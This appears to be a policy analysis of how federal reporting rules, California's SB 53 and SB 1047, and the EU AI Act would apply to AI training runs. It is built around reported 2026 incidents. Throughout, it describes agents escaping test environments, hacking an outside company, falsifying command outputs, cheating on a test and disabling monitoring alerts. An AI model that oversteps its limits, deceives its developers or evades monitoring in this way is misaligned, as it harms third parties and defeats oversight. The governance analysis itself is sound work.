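| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | |

The April answers would have described OpenAI's intended protections before staff noticed that they had failed. The July answers could have revealed the failure, but they would have come a month after the attack. An attentive official could have sent a follow-up question in June and received an answer within a week, but would have needed a reason to ask.

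The proposed rule never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump revoked the underlying order on his first day in office, which immediately halted the reporting requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the order's duty to report had been in effect until that day.

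### What officials learn about a famous company

The government already knew about OpenAI, but through the survey it could learn about a training run before the company announced the model. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, recalls that governments used to hear of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. Advance notice gives government testers time to prepare and lets cyber agencies help protect the run from theft.

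This matters more for models that a company does not release. The public had never heard of the OpenAI research model that did most of the hacking in July 2026. Officials would presumably have learned from a quarterly notice that a run of its size existed, but the notice would not have described how that run differed from the ones used to train the models OpenAI was selling.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

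Dean Ball, a policy analyst, had doubted since 2024 that compute was the right trigger at all. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, starts from the fact that compute is a cost. Banks generally want to grow, so a rule for large banks need not conflict with their main goal. But AI developers want to get the same results with less compute, and a legal threshold gives them one more reason to do so. As an example of the savings, Ball cites a model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of the parameters.

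Ball concluded that a regulator has two bad options. If it keeps the threshold where it is, falling costs will eventually bring much of the industry under the rule. If it raises the threshold along with the frontier, the rule will apply only to the largest companies, and smaller ones will soon match their models' abilities while staying below the threshold. Ball doubted that a rule for the largest companies would add much, because they already took safety seriously and tested their models extensively. He was still willing to keep reporting requirements for frontier-scale runs.

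Events have supported the argument about efficiency more than the assumption about large companies. OpenAI and Anthropic tested extensively, but their most harmful incidents happened during the tests.

By 2025, Ball was arguing for rules aimed at these companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that a law should apply to a developer based on characteristics of the company, such as spending more than a set amount each year on AI research or computation. They expect five to ten American firms to be at the frontier. Finance and insurance are already regulated this way because their risky products change too fast for a law that lists them.

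Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection to model-based rules is that a model's training compute explains less and less of the danger. Developers combine several models with other software, and the result also depends on how much compute the combined system uses when it runs. A rule that applies to the company can cover all of its conduct, including how it protects its technical secrets and whether it watches for employees sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be.

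The 2026 incidents support this part of their case. An entity-based rule could cover evaluations, experiments and internal use whether or not they count towards a training total. It might also have covered a case like ROME, the small Chinese agent that tried to mine cryptocurrency, if the law counted the spending of the large company behind the team. It would not have covered Irregular, the outside firm that built Anthropic's faulty tests, unless the developer's duties extended to its contractors.

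Defenders of thresholds reply that a regulator still has to decide which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would mean thousands of pointless evaluations and ruin many start-ups. Other criteria, such as the number of users, can often be measured only after release, when it may be too late. The article therefore proposes compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. If tests at one level find nothing dangerous, the regulator can raise the threshold. It could also count the computation used in reinforcement learning or in answering questions, to cover models that gain ability in those ways.

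This is a good argument for having a filter, but it doesn't refute Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, because annual spending is also a filter and a regulator can measure it before a model is released. The two triggers would give different results mostly for companies that are new or unusually efficient. A start-up could exceed a compute threshold in its first large run while its annual spending was still below the limit, and a rich company could train a dangerous small model that only the spending test would cover. Both triggers would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, so for them the choice of trigger matters much less than the questions on the form.

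### Reports that an official could use during a run

Belfield lists better questions. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, and to continue developing a model only if the remaining risks stayed below set thresholds. Belfield works out what these companies could tell a government before a run begins. The table pairs the items with possible uses, some suggested by Belfield and others that follow from the incidents of 2026.

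| Item in the report | What an official could do with it |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Book testers, and know until when a question can still affect the run |
| Expected compute | See which legal duties will apply, and check the figure against the dates and the hardware |
| Description of the training data | Prepare suitable tests, for example for biological abilities if the data include biological sequences |
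| Expected capabilities | Ask whether the safeguards that the company's own framework requires at that level are ready |
| Planned checks and conditions for continuing | Ask for the results on the planned dates, and question a run that continues after failing a condition |
| Location and owner of the cluster | Know whom to call and where to send an inspector |
| Security measures | Look for weak points and offer help |
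| Evaluators, their resources and their time | Object to a test that is too short, and check later whether it took place |

An official can check several of these items against one another. If a company expects to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations and has booked 50,000 H100 chips for eight weeks, the figures agree. If it has booked 100,000 chips for twelve weeks, the chips could perform three times as many operations, and the official should ask what the rest are for. There may be an innocent explanation, such as experiments or tests, but a regulator would want to know about those too.

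Belfield thinks the burden would be small because companies planning a large run already have this information. He accepts that some of it is commercially sensitive or could help attackers, and suggests giving the details only to governments. A harder problem is that a company can sincerely report its plan and still be wrong, as Anthropic was about its test machines.

The conditions for continuing are the most useful item when a run is going wrong. Suppose that in April 2026 OpenAI had filed a promise to pause any run in which an agent reached the internet. Staff who saw agents online in May would have had a written rule to follow, instead of judging for themselves how serious it was. An official who heard about it could have asked why the run was continuing, without first proving that it was dangerous.

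But the official would have had to hear about it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed in its comments on the Commerce rule that companies report unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it. OpenAI staff saw the agents online around 26 May, so the company would have had to report them by about 2 June, more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Even this depends on communication inside the company, since the leaders responsible for incidents at OpenAI did not learn of the agents' message board for six weeks.

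## California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required AI developers to report certain incidents since 1 January 2026. The law's first big test was the attack on Hugging Face, which state officials concluded OpenAI did not have to report. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have given developers safety duties before training began. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

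### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The revoked federal order also set its threshold at 10^26. Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. OpenAI and Anthropic are both far above that.

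SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it protects the weights of unreleased models, and how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law leaves most of the framework's content to the company, including the capability thresholds and the safeguards.

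SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A company could therefore leave a leaky test network out of its framework if it saw no way the leak could lead to a disaster of that size.

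Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Of the duties in SB 53, this one comes closest to covering a training run in progress. But a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The federal order's rule on test results has the same gap. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do a risk assessment badly or skip it if a duty to report depends on the assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it. The California Legislature exempted the summaries from the state's Public Records Act, so outsiders can't check them.

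Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. The report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The law also protects certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists this whistleblower protection among the law's main parts. The protection could matter a great deal when staff see a problem that managers do not report.

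A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run at the threshold costs $70 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is about 1.4% of the cost of such a run. SB 53 does not require a company to tell the state before it starts a run, and it gives no official the power to halt one.

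### Was the attack a critical safety incident?

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53, according to Arnold and Llerena. Anything the definition leaves out therefore goes unreported under all three laws. Arnold and Llerena reviewed the definition's four categories in July, soon after OpenAI's disclosure.

One category covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and copied private code, but there are no reports of physical injury.

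Another covers catastrophic harm, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack was far below that scale.

SB 53 has a separate category for loss of control of a model, but again only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in any ordinary sense, and the attorney general has since described the events that way, but without an injury they don't count as loss of control under SB 53.

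The remaining category covers deception and does not require anyone to be harmed. An incident is reportable under it only if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought the deception element was arguable. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but they may simply have used every means they had, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. Wijk and colleagues strengthened the case for deception in August by reporting the falsified command outputs. But if OpenAI is right that its monitors' logs were unaffected, the agents may not have managed to "subvert" monitoring. A later discovery fits the wording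 better. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Readers of the statute disagree about its exception for evaluations. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. The exception makes sense for a company that deliberately tempts a model to lie in order to study the result. If it covered every evaluation, it would exclude the activity in which the worst incidents of 2026 took place. Under either reading, it could not apply to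 the May message board, which agents started during training.

Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. The attack caused no injuries and limited financial harm, far short of mass death or a billion dollars in damage. But the agents carried out an autonomous cyberattack and escaped their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. Only the damage was too small to meet the definition. A developer that learns that hundreds of its agents can cooperate in such an attack also has good reason to raise its estimate of what they might do next time. The statute does not specify, however, how much new evidence makes an increase "material".

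This uncertainty is a flaw in a reporting rule. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often need more information before they can tell whether an event involved deception or a higher risk, and reports are meant to provide it. Under SB 53, the company must make that judgment first, and if it decides that the incident does not qualify, the state may never learn of it.

### The state's narrow reading

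At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the emergency office's Homeland Security Division, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's technical report and the outside investigators' findings came out more than two weeks later, so the office reached this view without most of the evidence of concealment.

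Its spokesperson later defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. That aim is reasonable, because large companies deal with minor security incidents all the time, and an office that received reports of all of them could easily miss an important one. But a definition can exclude stolen laptops and still include an AI system that breaks into another company. Arnold and Llerena propose that reporting should depend on what can be learned from an event, namely whether it was unexpected, shows advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as hacking, or exposes a failure of safety or security. They argue that states can use a wide definition because the reports are so short. The narrow categories could then trigger longer and more burdensome disclosures.

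According to Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover the intrusions at Anthropic and Meta, or a May episode in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

A wider definition would not by itself have produced a faster warning. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, so a 15-day deadline starting then would have expired on 4 August. OpenAI told the public two weeks earlier, on 21 July. A report could have helped prevent the attack only if the duty to report had applied to earlier events, such as the hijacking of the German website in May or the alert of 27 June.

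### OpenAI's request for mandatory monitoring

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during development, including training and evaluation, for serious incidents such as breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

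Such a duty would apply at the right stage, whereas SB 53's requirements mostly concern published documents, releases and harm that has already happened. It would also have applied to OpenAI's research runs, which the company had monitored too little. But on 27 June the monitoring worked, and the run continued anyway. A company could comply with a duty to monitor and still let a run continue after an alert, unless the law also specified which alerts require a pause and who must order it.

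Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request could protect established companies from competition. Monitoring needs staff, software and computing power, and OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused great cost and delay. The effect on smaller companies would depend on where in SB 53 lawmakers put the monitoring duty. If they added it to the duties of large developers, companies with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

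### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November. It was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53, which the attorney general enforces.

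The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while removing their safeguards and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. To win on this point, the state has to prove that the company's statements were misleading, but not that a model deceived anyone or that a catastrophe was close.

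A public nuisance is an activity that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such testing. A nuisance claim can cover a continuing danger as well as past damage, which suits this case because the state is mainly concerned about future attacks.

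These older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Under SB 53, Bonta could seek a penalty for a late report or a breach of the framework, but the lawsuit asks a court to order OpenAI to train and test its models safely. It also asks that OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would come to

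80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count differently, for example by the number of customers whom a statement misled, and arrive at a far larger sum. Still, the order to change how OpenAI works is the part that could affect future runs. It would resemble the conditions of a licence, except that a judge would impose them on one company after the damage.

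SB 53 might still be relevant. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws, and the attorney general alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Breaking those policies would also violate SB 53, but only if they are part of the framework that OpenAI published.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The attorney general announced "at least 80 cyber incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). These descriptions differ, because an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden server inside the company is in some sense out of control but hasn't attacked anybody. IBTimes UK notes that the 80 are the company's own reports and not confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, the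 total exceeds what OpenAI had disclosed publicly and what outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Hardly any of these incidents can have led to death, injury or a billion dollars in damage, so SB 53 would have brought few of them, if any, to the state's attention.

The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena in the autumn and says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found the first link themselves while investigating an alert on their own systems. The difference may matter in court, though in both versions OpenAI understood what had happened only after the attack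 was over.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company told the Associated Press that since July it had published detailed reports, including an independent one, and strengthened its safeguards. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's claim that the problem is common. They don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its oversight, and a widespread danger can still be a nuisance. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

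### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect against unauthorised access and misuse, and be able to carry out a full shutdown. The bill defined a full shutdown to include stopping the training itself and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

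| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Written protocol, security, ability to shut down | No duty tied to the start of a run |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident report | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Court orders | Attorney general could seek one before any harm | The law provides only for penalties |
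| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 was not a licensing law. A developer would have had to prepare and file its protocol, but could then have started training without anyone's consent. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation before it hurt anybody, while the large penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a run costing $70 million in compute, the first of these penalties could have reached $7 million. (The bill's $100 million threshold would have exempted a run that cheap, so the penalties on covered models could have been higher still.)

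Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", KQED reports, because smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. Eight members of Congress from California had written to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, and OpenAI's leaders also opposed it.

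ROME, the small Chinese agent, gives some support to the objection about small models. But the attack on Hugging Face came from two of OpenAI's most capable models. A law based on the setting in which customers use a system would have done little about the attack, because it happened before customers had access to the main model involved. The concerns of 2024 are also less hypothetical than the eight members of Congress believed, though two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna prefers a federal institute that would regulate reinforcement learning.

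After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as very light-touch. Lawmakers kept the 10^26-operation threshold, which Newsom had criticised, but dropped most of the duties that applied to a training run before anything went wrong.

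### Would SB 1047 have made a difference?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because a developer could have triggered the bill in several ways. He is probably right about reporting. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls. Both fit the agents' behaviour, and neither requires a death or a deceptive model. OpenAI's main remaining argument would have been that the incident did not demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, much as SB 53 leaves room to argue about catastrophic risk.

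Prevention is a separate matter, and here the duties differ a good deal in what they could have achieved.

SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which critics and supporters called a kill switch, would probably have changed little. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and did so in July. On 27 June the on-call staff could have ended the evaluation, but advised against it.

The written protocol could have helped with that decision, because it had to describe in detail when the developer would carry out a full shutdown. If OpenAI had written that it would stop when agents took administrator control of a server, the staff would have had an instruction to follow. But OpenAI would have written the protocol itself, with critical harms in mind, and might have included an attack on a power grid but left out the package server.

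Like the federal questionnaire, the bill's security duties dealt with keeping spies, thieves and other outsiders from getting access to the model. They could have helped prevent theft, but they were less suited to a model that attacked its own test environment. The bill also required developers to assess a model before using it, except when they used it only for training or reasonable evaluation. That exception would probably have covered ExploitGym.

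An outside auditor would have had a better chance of finding the weak point. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and required companies to do more to guard against loss of control. An auditor with a legal right to examine a developer's compliance could have asked about containment, which the investigators OpenAI invited in August had agreed not to assess. But it would have taken luck for the audit to come at a useful time. The bill required the first annual audit in 2026, so OpenAI could have scheduled it for the autumn, and an auditor who visited in February would not have seen what agents did to the server in May.

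The remaining measures are the 72-hour report and the court order. If OpenAI had recognised the alert of 27 June as a reportable incident, the attorney general would have heard of it by 30 June, ten days before the attack began. A court can issue a temporary order within days. But someone in the attorney general's office would have had to understand the report, conclude that OpenAI was violating the law, and persuade a judge, while the company's staff believed that the run could safely continue. Bonta's office actually sued four months after the attack, with far more evidence.

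So Wiener's claim is strongest on what the state would have known. SB 1047 would have given officials a fair chance of hearing about the trouble in time, and given OpenAI's staff a reason to decide in advance when to stop, but it would not have guaranteed that either acted. The bill's other effect is harder to test. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local they thought it would have brought state policy forward by about two years, and by the summer of 2026 auditors and officials might have had some practice.

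### The proposals of November 2026

California has since moved back towards SB 1047. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verifiers of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. State Senator Josh Becker has proposed a Frontier AI Safety Act that would require major developers to undergo independent verification and devote a set share of their research to safety, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026).

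On 18 November, two days after the lawsuit, Newsom published recommendations that go further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards, whereas SB 53 lets companies write their own. Independent testing would continue through all stages of training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

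An article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, gives more detail. The shutdown procedures would include halting training and disabling autonomous agents, and independent specialists would regularly test the procedures. A shutdown order would stay in force while the company challenged it in court. The deadline for reporting serious incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. These changes need legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature to pass them.

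The shorter deadline would matter if lawmakers also widened the definition of an incident to include warnings like the two early ones at OpenAI. The deadline could then have run from the day staff saw the agents online or the day the monitoring tool raised its alert. The attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July.

| Deadline | Agents seen online, about 26 May | Alert of 27 June |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days (SB 53) | 10 June | 12 July |
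| 72 hours (SB 1047) | 29 May | 30 June |
| 48 hours (November proposal) | 28 May | 29 June |

Even under SB 53's deadline, a report of the first warning would have left the state a month to act. A report of the June alert, filed on the last permitted day, would have arrived in the middle of the attack under SB 53 but 11 days before it under the November proposal.

The emergency power would have been harder to use in time. The state would intervene only when there was a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the company could not or would not act. After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's staff thought the run could go on, and the attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away. By 11 July, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, but Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, and OpenAI did not know its agents were there.

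## The EU AI Act: notification that leads to evaluation duties

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act by demanding records from the developers of the largest AI models, testing the models itself and keeping them off the European market. These powers took effect about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Under the Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. But the Act excludes research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market, and it is disputed whether that exclusion covers what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic.

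### From the threshold to the notice

These rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. Article 51 classifies such a model as one "with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as risk that comes from such capabilities, can spread widely, and has a significant impact on the EU market, for example through harm to public health or security.

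Article 52 gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when the model meets the threshold or when the developer learns that it will, whichever is earlier. The Commission notes in its guidelines that developers allocate computing power well in advance, and it expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins.

Take the earlier example of a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP that lasts eight weeks. At a steady pace, it passes the threshold after

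56 days × 10^25 ÷ (1.2 × 10^26) ≈ 4.7 days

If the company waited for that moment, its notice would be due around day 19. If it made its estimate beforehand, the notice would be due within two weeks of the estimate, possibly before the run started. Either way, the Commission would hear of the run with at least five weeks left.

The notice would look the same for the careful Company A and the careless Company B. A developer can argue in the notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept good safeguards as proof, because it treats them as part of the developer's duties. Both companies' models would therefore remain classified as posing systemic risk.

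The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. In principle, this covers small but dangerous models that a rule based only on compute would miss. The Commission must also publish a list of all models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets. This list is a registry, but a model does not have to be listed before a company trains it.

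### Four duties

The duties of these developers are in Article 55. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises them:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods and up-to-date tools, including adversarial tests that try to expose its risks
- assess and reduce systemic risks, whether they come from developing, selling or using the model
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers
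- protect the model and its physical infrastructure well enough to prevent theft, misuse or widespread consequences of a malfunction

The first duty goes further than the American order of 2023, which did not require any tests. The last duty is broader than the security rules in that order and in SB 1047 because it is not limited to outside attackers. A model that breaks out of its test environment could count as a malfunction with widespread consequences.

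According to the guidelines, the developer has to assess and reduce risks continuously from the start of the large pre-training run. Anything the developer later does to the model, such as reinforcement learning, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. One thorough test before release, like Company B's, would therefore not be enough.

The reporting duty is also wider than California's. In the AI Office's view, serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its infrastructure, and the guidelines give cyberattacks and a model copying its own parameters out of the company as examples. Such a breach counts even if it kills nobody and causes less than a billion dollars in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fits this description well. The takeover of OpenAI's package server on 26 June arguably fits too, since agents gained administrator control of part of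 the company's infrastructure. A prompt report of that takeover could have reached Brussels before the attack began on 10 July. The notes that agents left for each other in May would be harder to call a serious breach.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how often a developer must test or when it must stop. Much of that detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site.

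A signatory writes a safety framework and tests the model throughout its development. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points early on, a full assessment of systemic risks before the model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards. Another law firm, Kennedys, explains that the signatory must also check that its framework still works at least once a year after release, and sooner if it has reason to doubt this.

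The most important promise for a run in progress is in Measure 4.2, quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Signatories will "only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This rule for stopping a run applies before release, and SB 53 has no similar rule.

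The Code addresses internal use mainly through disclosure. In a Model Report to the AI Office, the signatory describes how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories must consider a danger that arises mostly inside the company.

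The developer first judges whether all this is enough and explains in its framework why the remaining risks are acceptable. The AI Office then assesses whether the developer has complied. Samwald and colleagues state in the document that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing still has advantages, because the Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code and may reduce a fine for those that do. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it meets its duties, and can expect more requests for information and access.

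Under this arrangement, the same on-call staff at OpenAI would still have made the decision of 27 June, and Measure 4.2 would not have required them to ask an official first. Under the Code, officials could still have asked OpenAI when it determined that the risks of these tests were acceptable, and whether it reconsidered after agents took over the server. The lack of a written answer would have been enough to suggest a breach of the Code.

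### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them during the first year. It now has four main powers under the Act, and procedural rules of July 2026 add a fifth, but few of these powers could directly affect a training run.

| Power | Possible effect on a run in progress |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | Officials could learn of alerts, test plans and decisions to continue |
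| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Testers could examine a model during development |
| Request measures (Article 93) | Could lead to new safeguards, but only after an evaluation; limits on sale do not affect training |
| Fine the developer (Article 101) | Deters, but comes after the event |
| Order interim measures (procedural rules) | Could be quick; the one example given is to block release |

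The AI Office's most far-reaching power is evaluation. Under Article 92, it may test a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as any level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the testers do.

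A developer cannot set the questions in a Commission evaluation, whereas OpenAI set them for the investigators it invited. The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it must consider their ties to the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

Even so, such an evaluation could miss the fault at Anthropic. Evaluators get access to the model and the machines that host it, but the open connection was in a test environment that an outside firm had built. Officials could ask about that environment in what the Act calls a structured dialogue, which covers internal testing and safeguards, but Anthropic did not know about the connection. The evaluators could find it only if they interpreted "infrastructure" broadly enough to include the contractor's machines.

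The procedural rules also let the Commission decide how, and for how long, a developer shares information in real time or nearly so. This provision covers how information is sent and does not by itself require a company to supply any. But if the Commission combined it with a request for information, it could receive severe alerts from a training run as they occurred. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would then have reached an official on the same day.

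An official would have had less power to act on such an alert. Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure. It can ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and a representative in the EU. It can ask for measures that reduce risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict a model's sale, or to withdraw or recall the model. The article does not mention stopping a training run. A request to reduce risk could perhaps include a pause, but the AI Office would first have had to consult the board, obtain access and complete an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents began their attack only 13 days after the alert.

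Interim measures could be faster. The Commission may order them in urgent cases if there appears at first sight to be an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission's own procedural rules give blocking a release as an example and do not exclude other orders, such as one to disconnect the test machines. A developer might contest such an order because the power to impose interim measures is set out in these rules, and Article 93 does not mention it. The rules entered into force on 10 August, four weeks after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

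The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

Above that, the percentage applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. This gives a large developer a financial reason to take precautions if it believes the Act covers its research.

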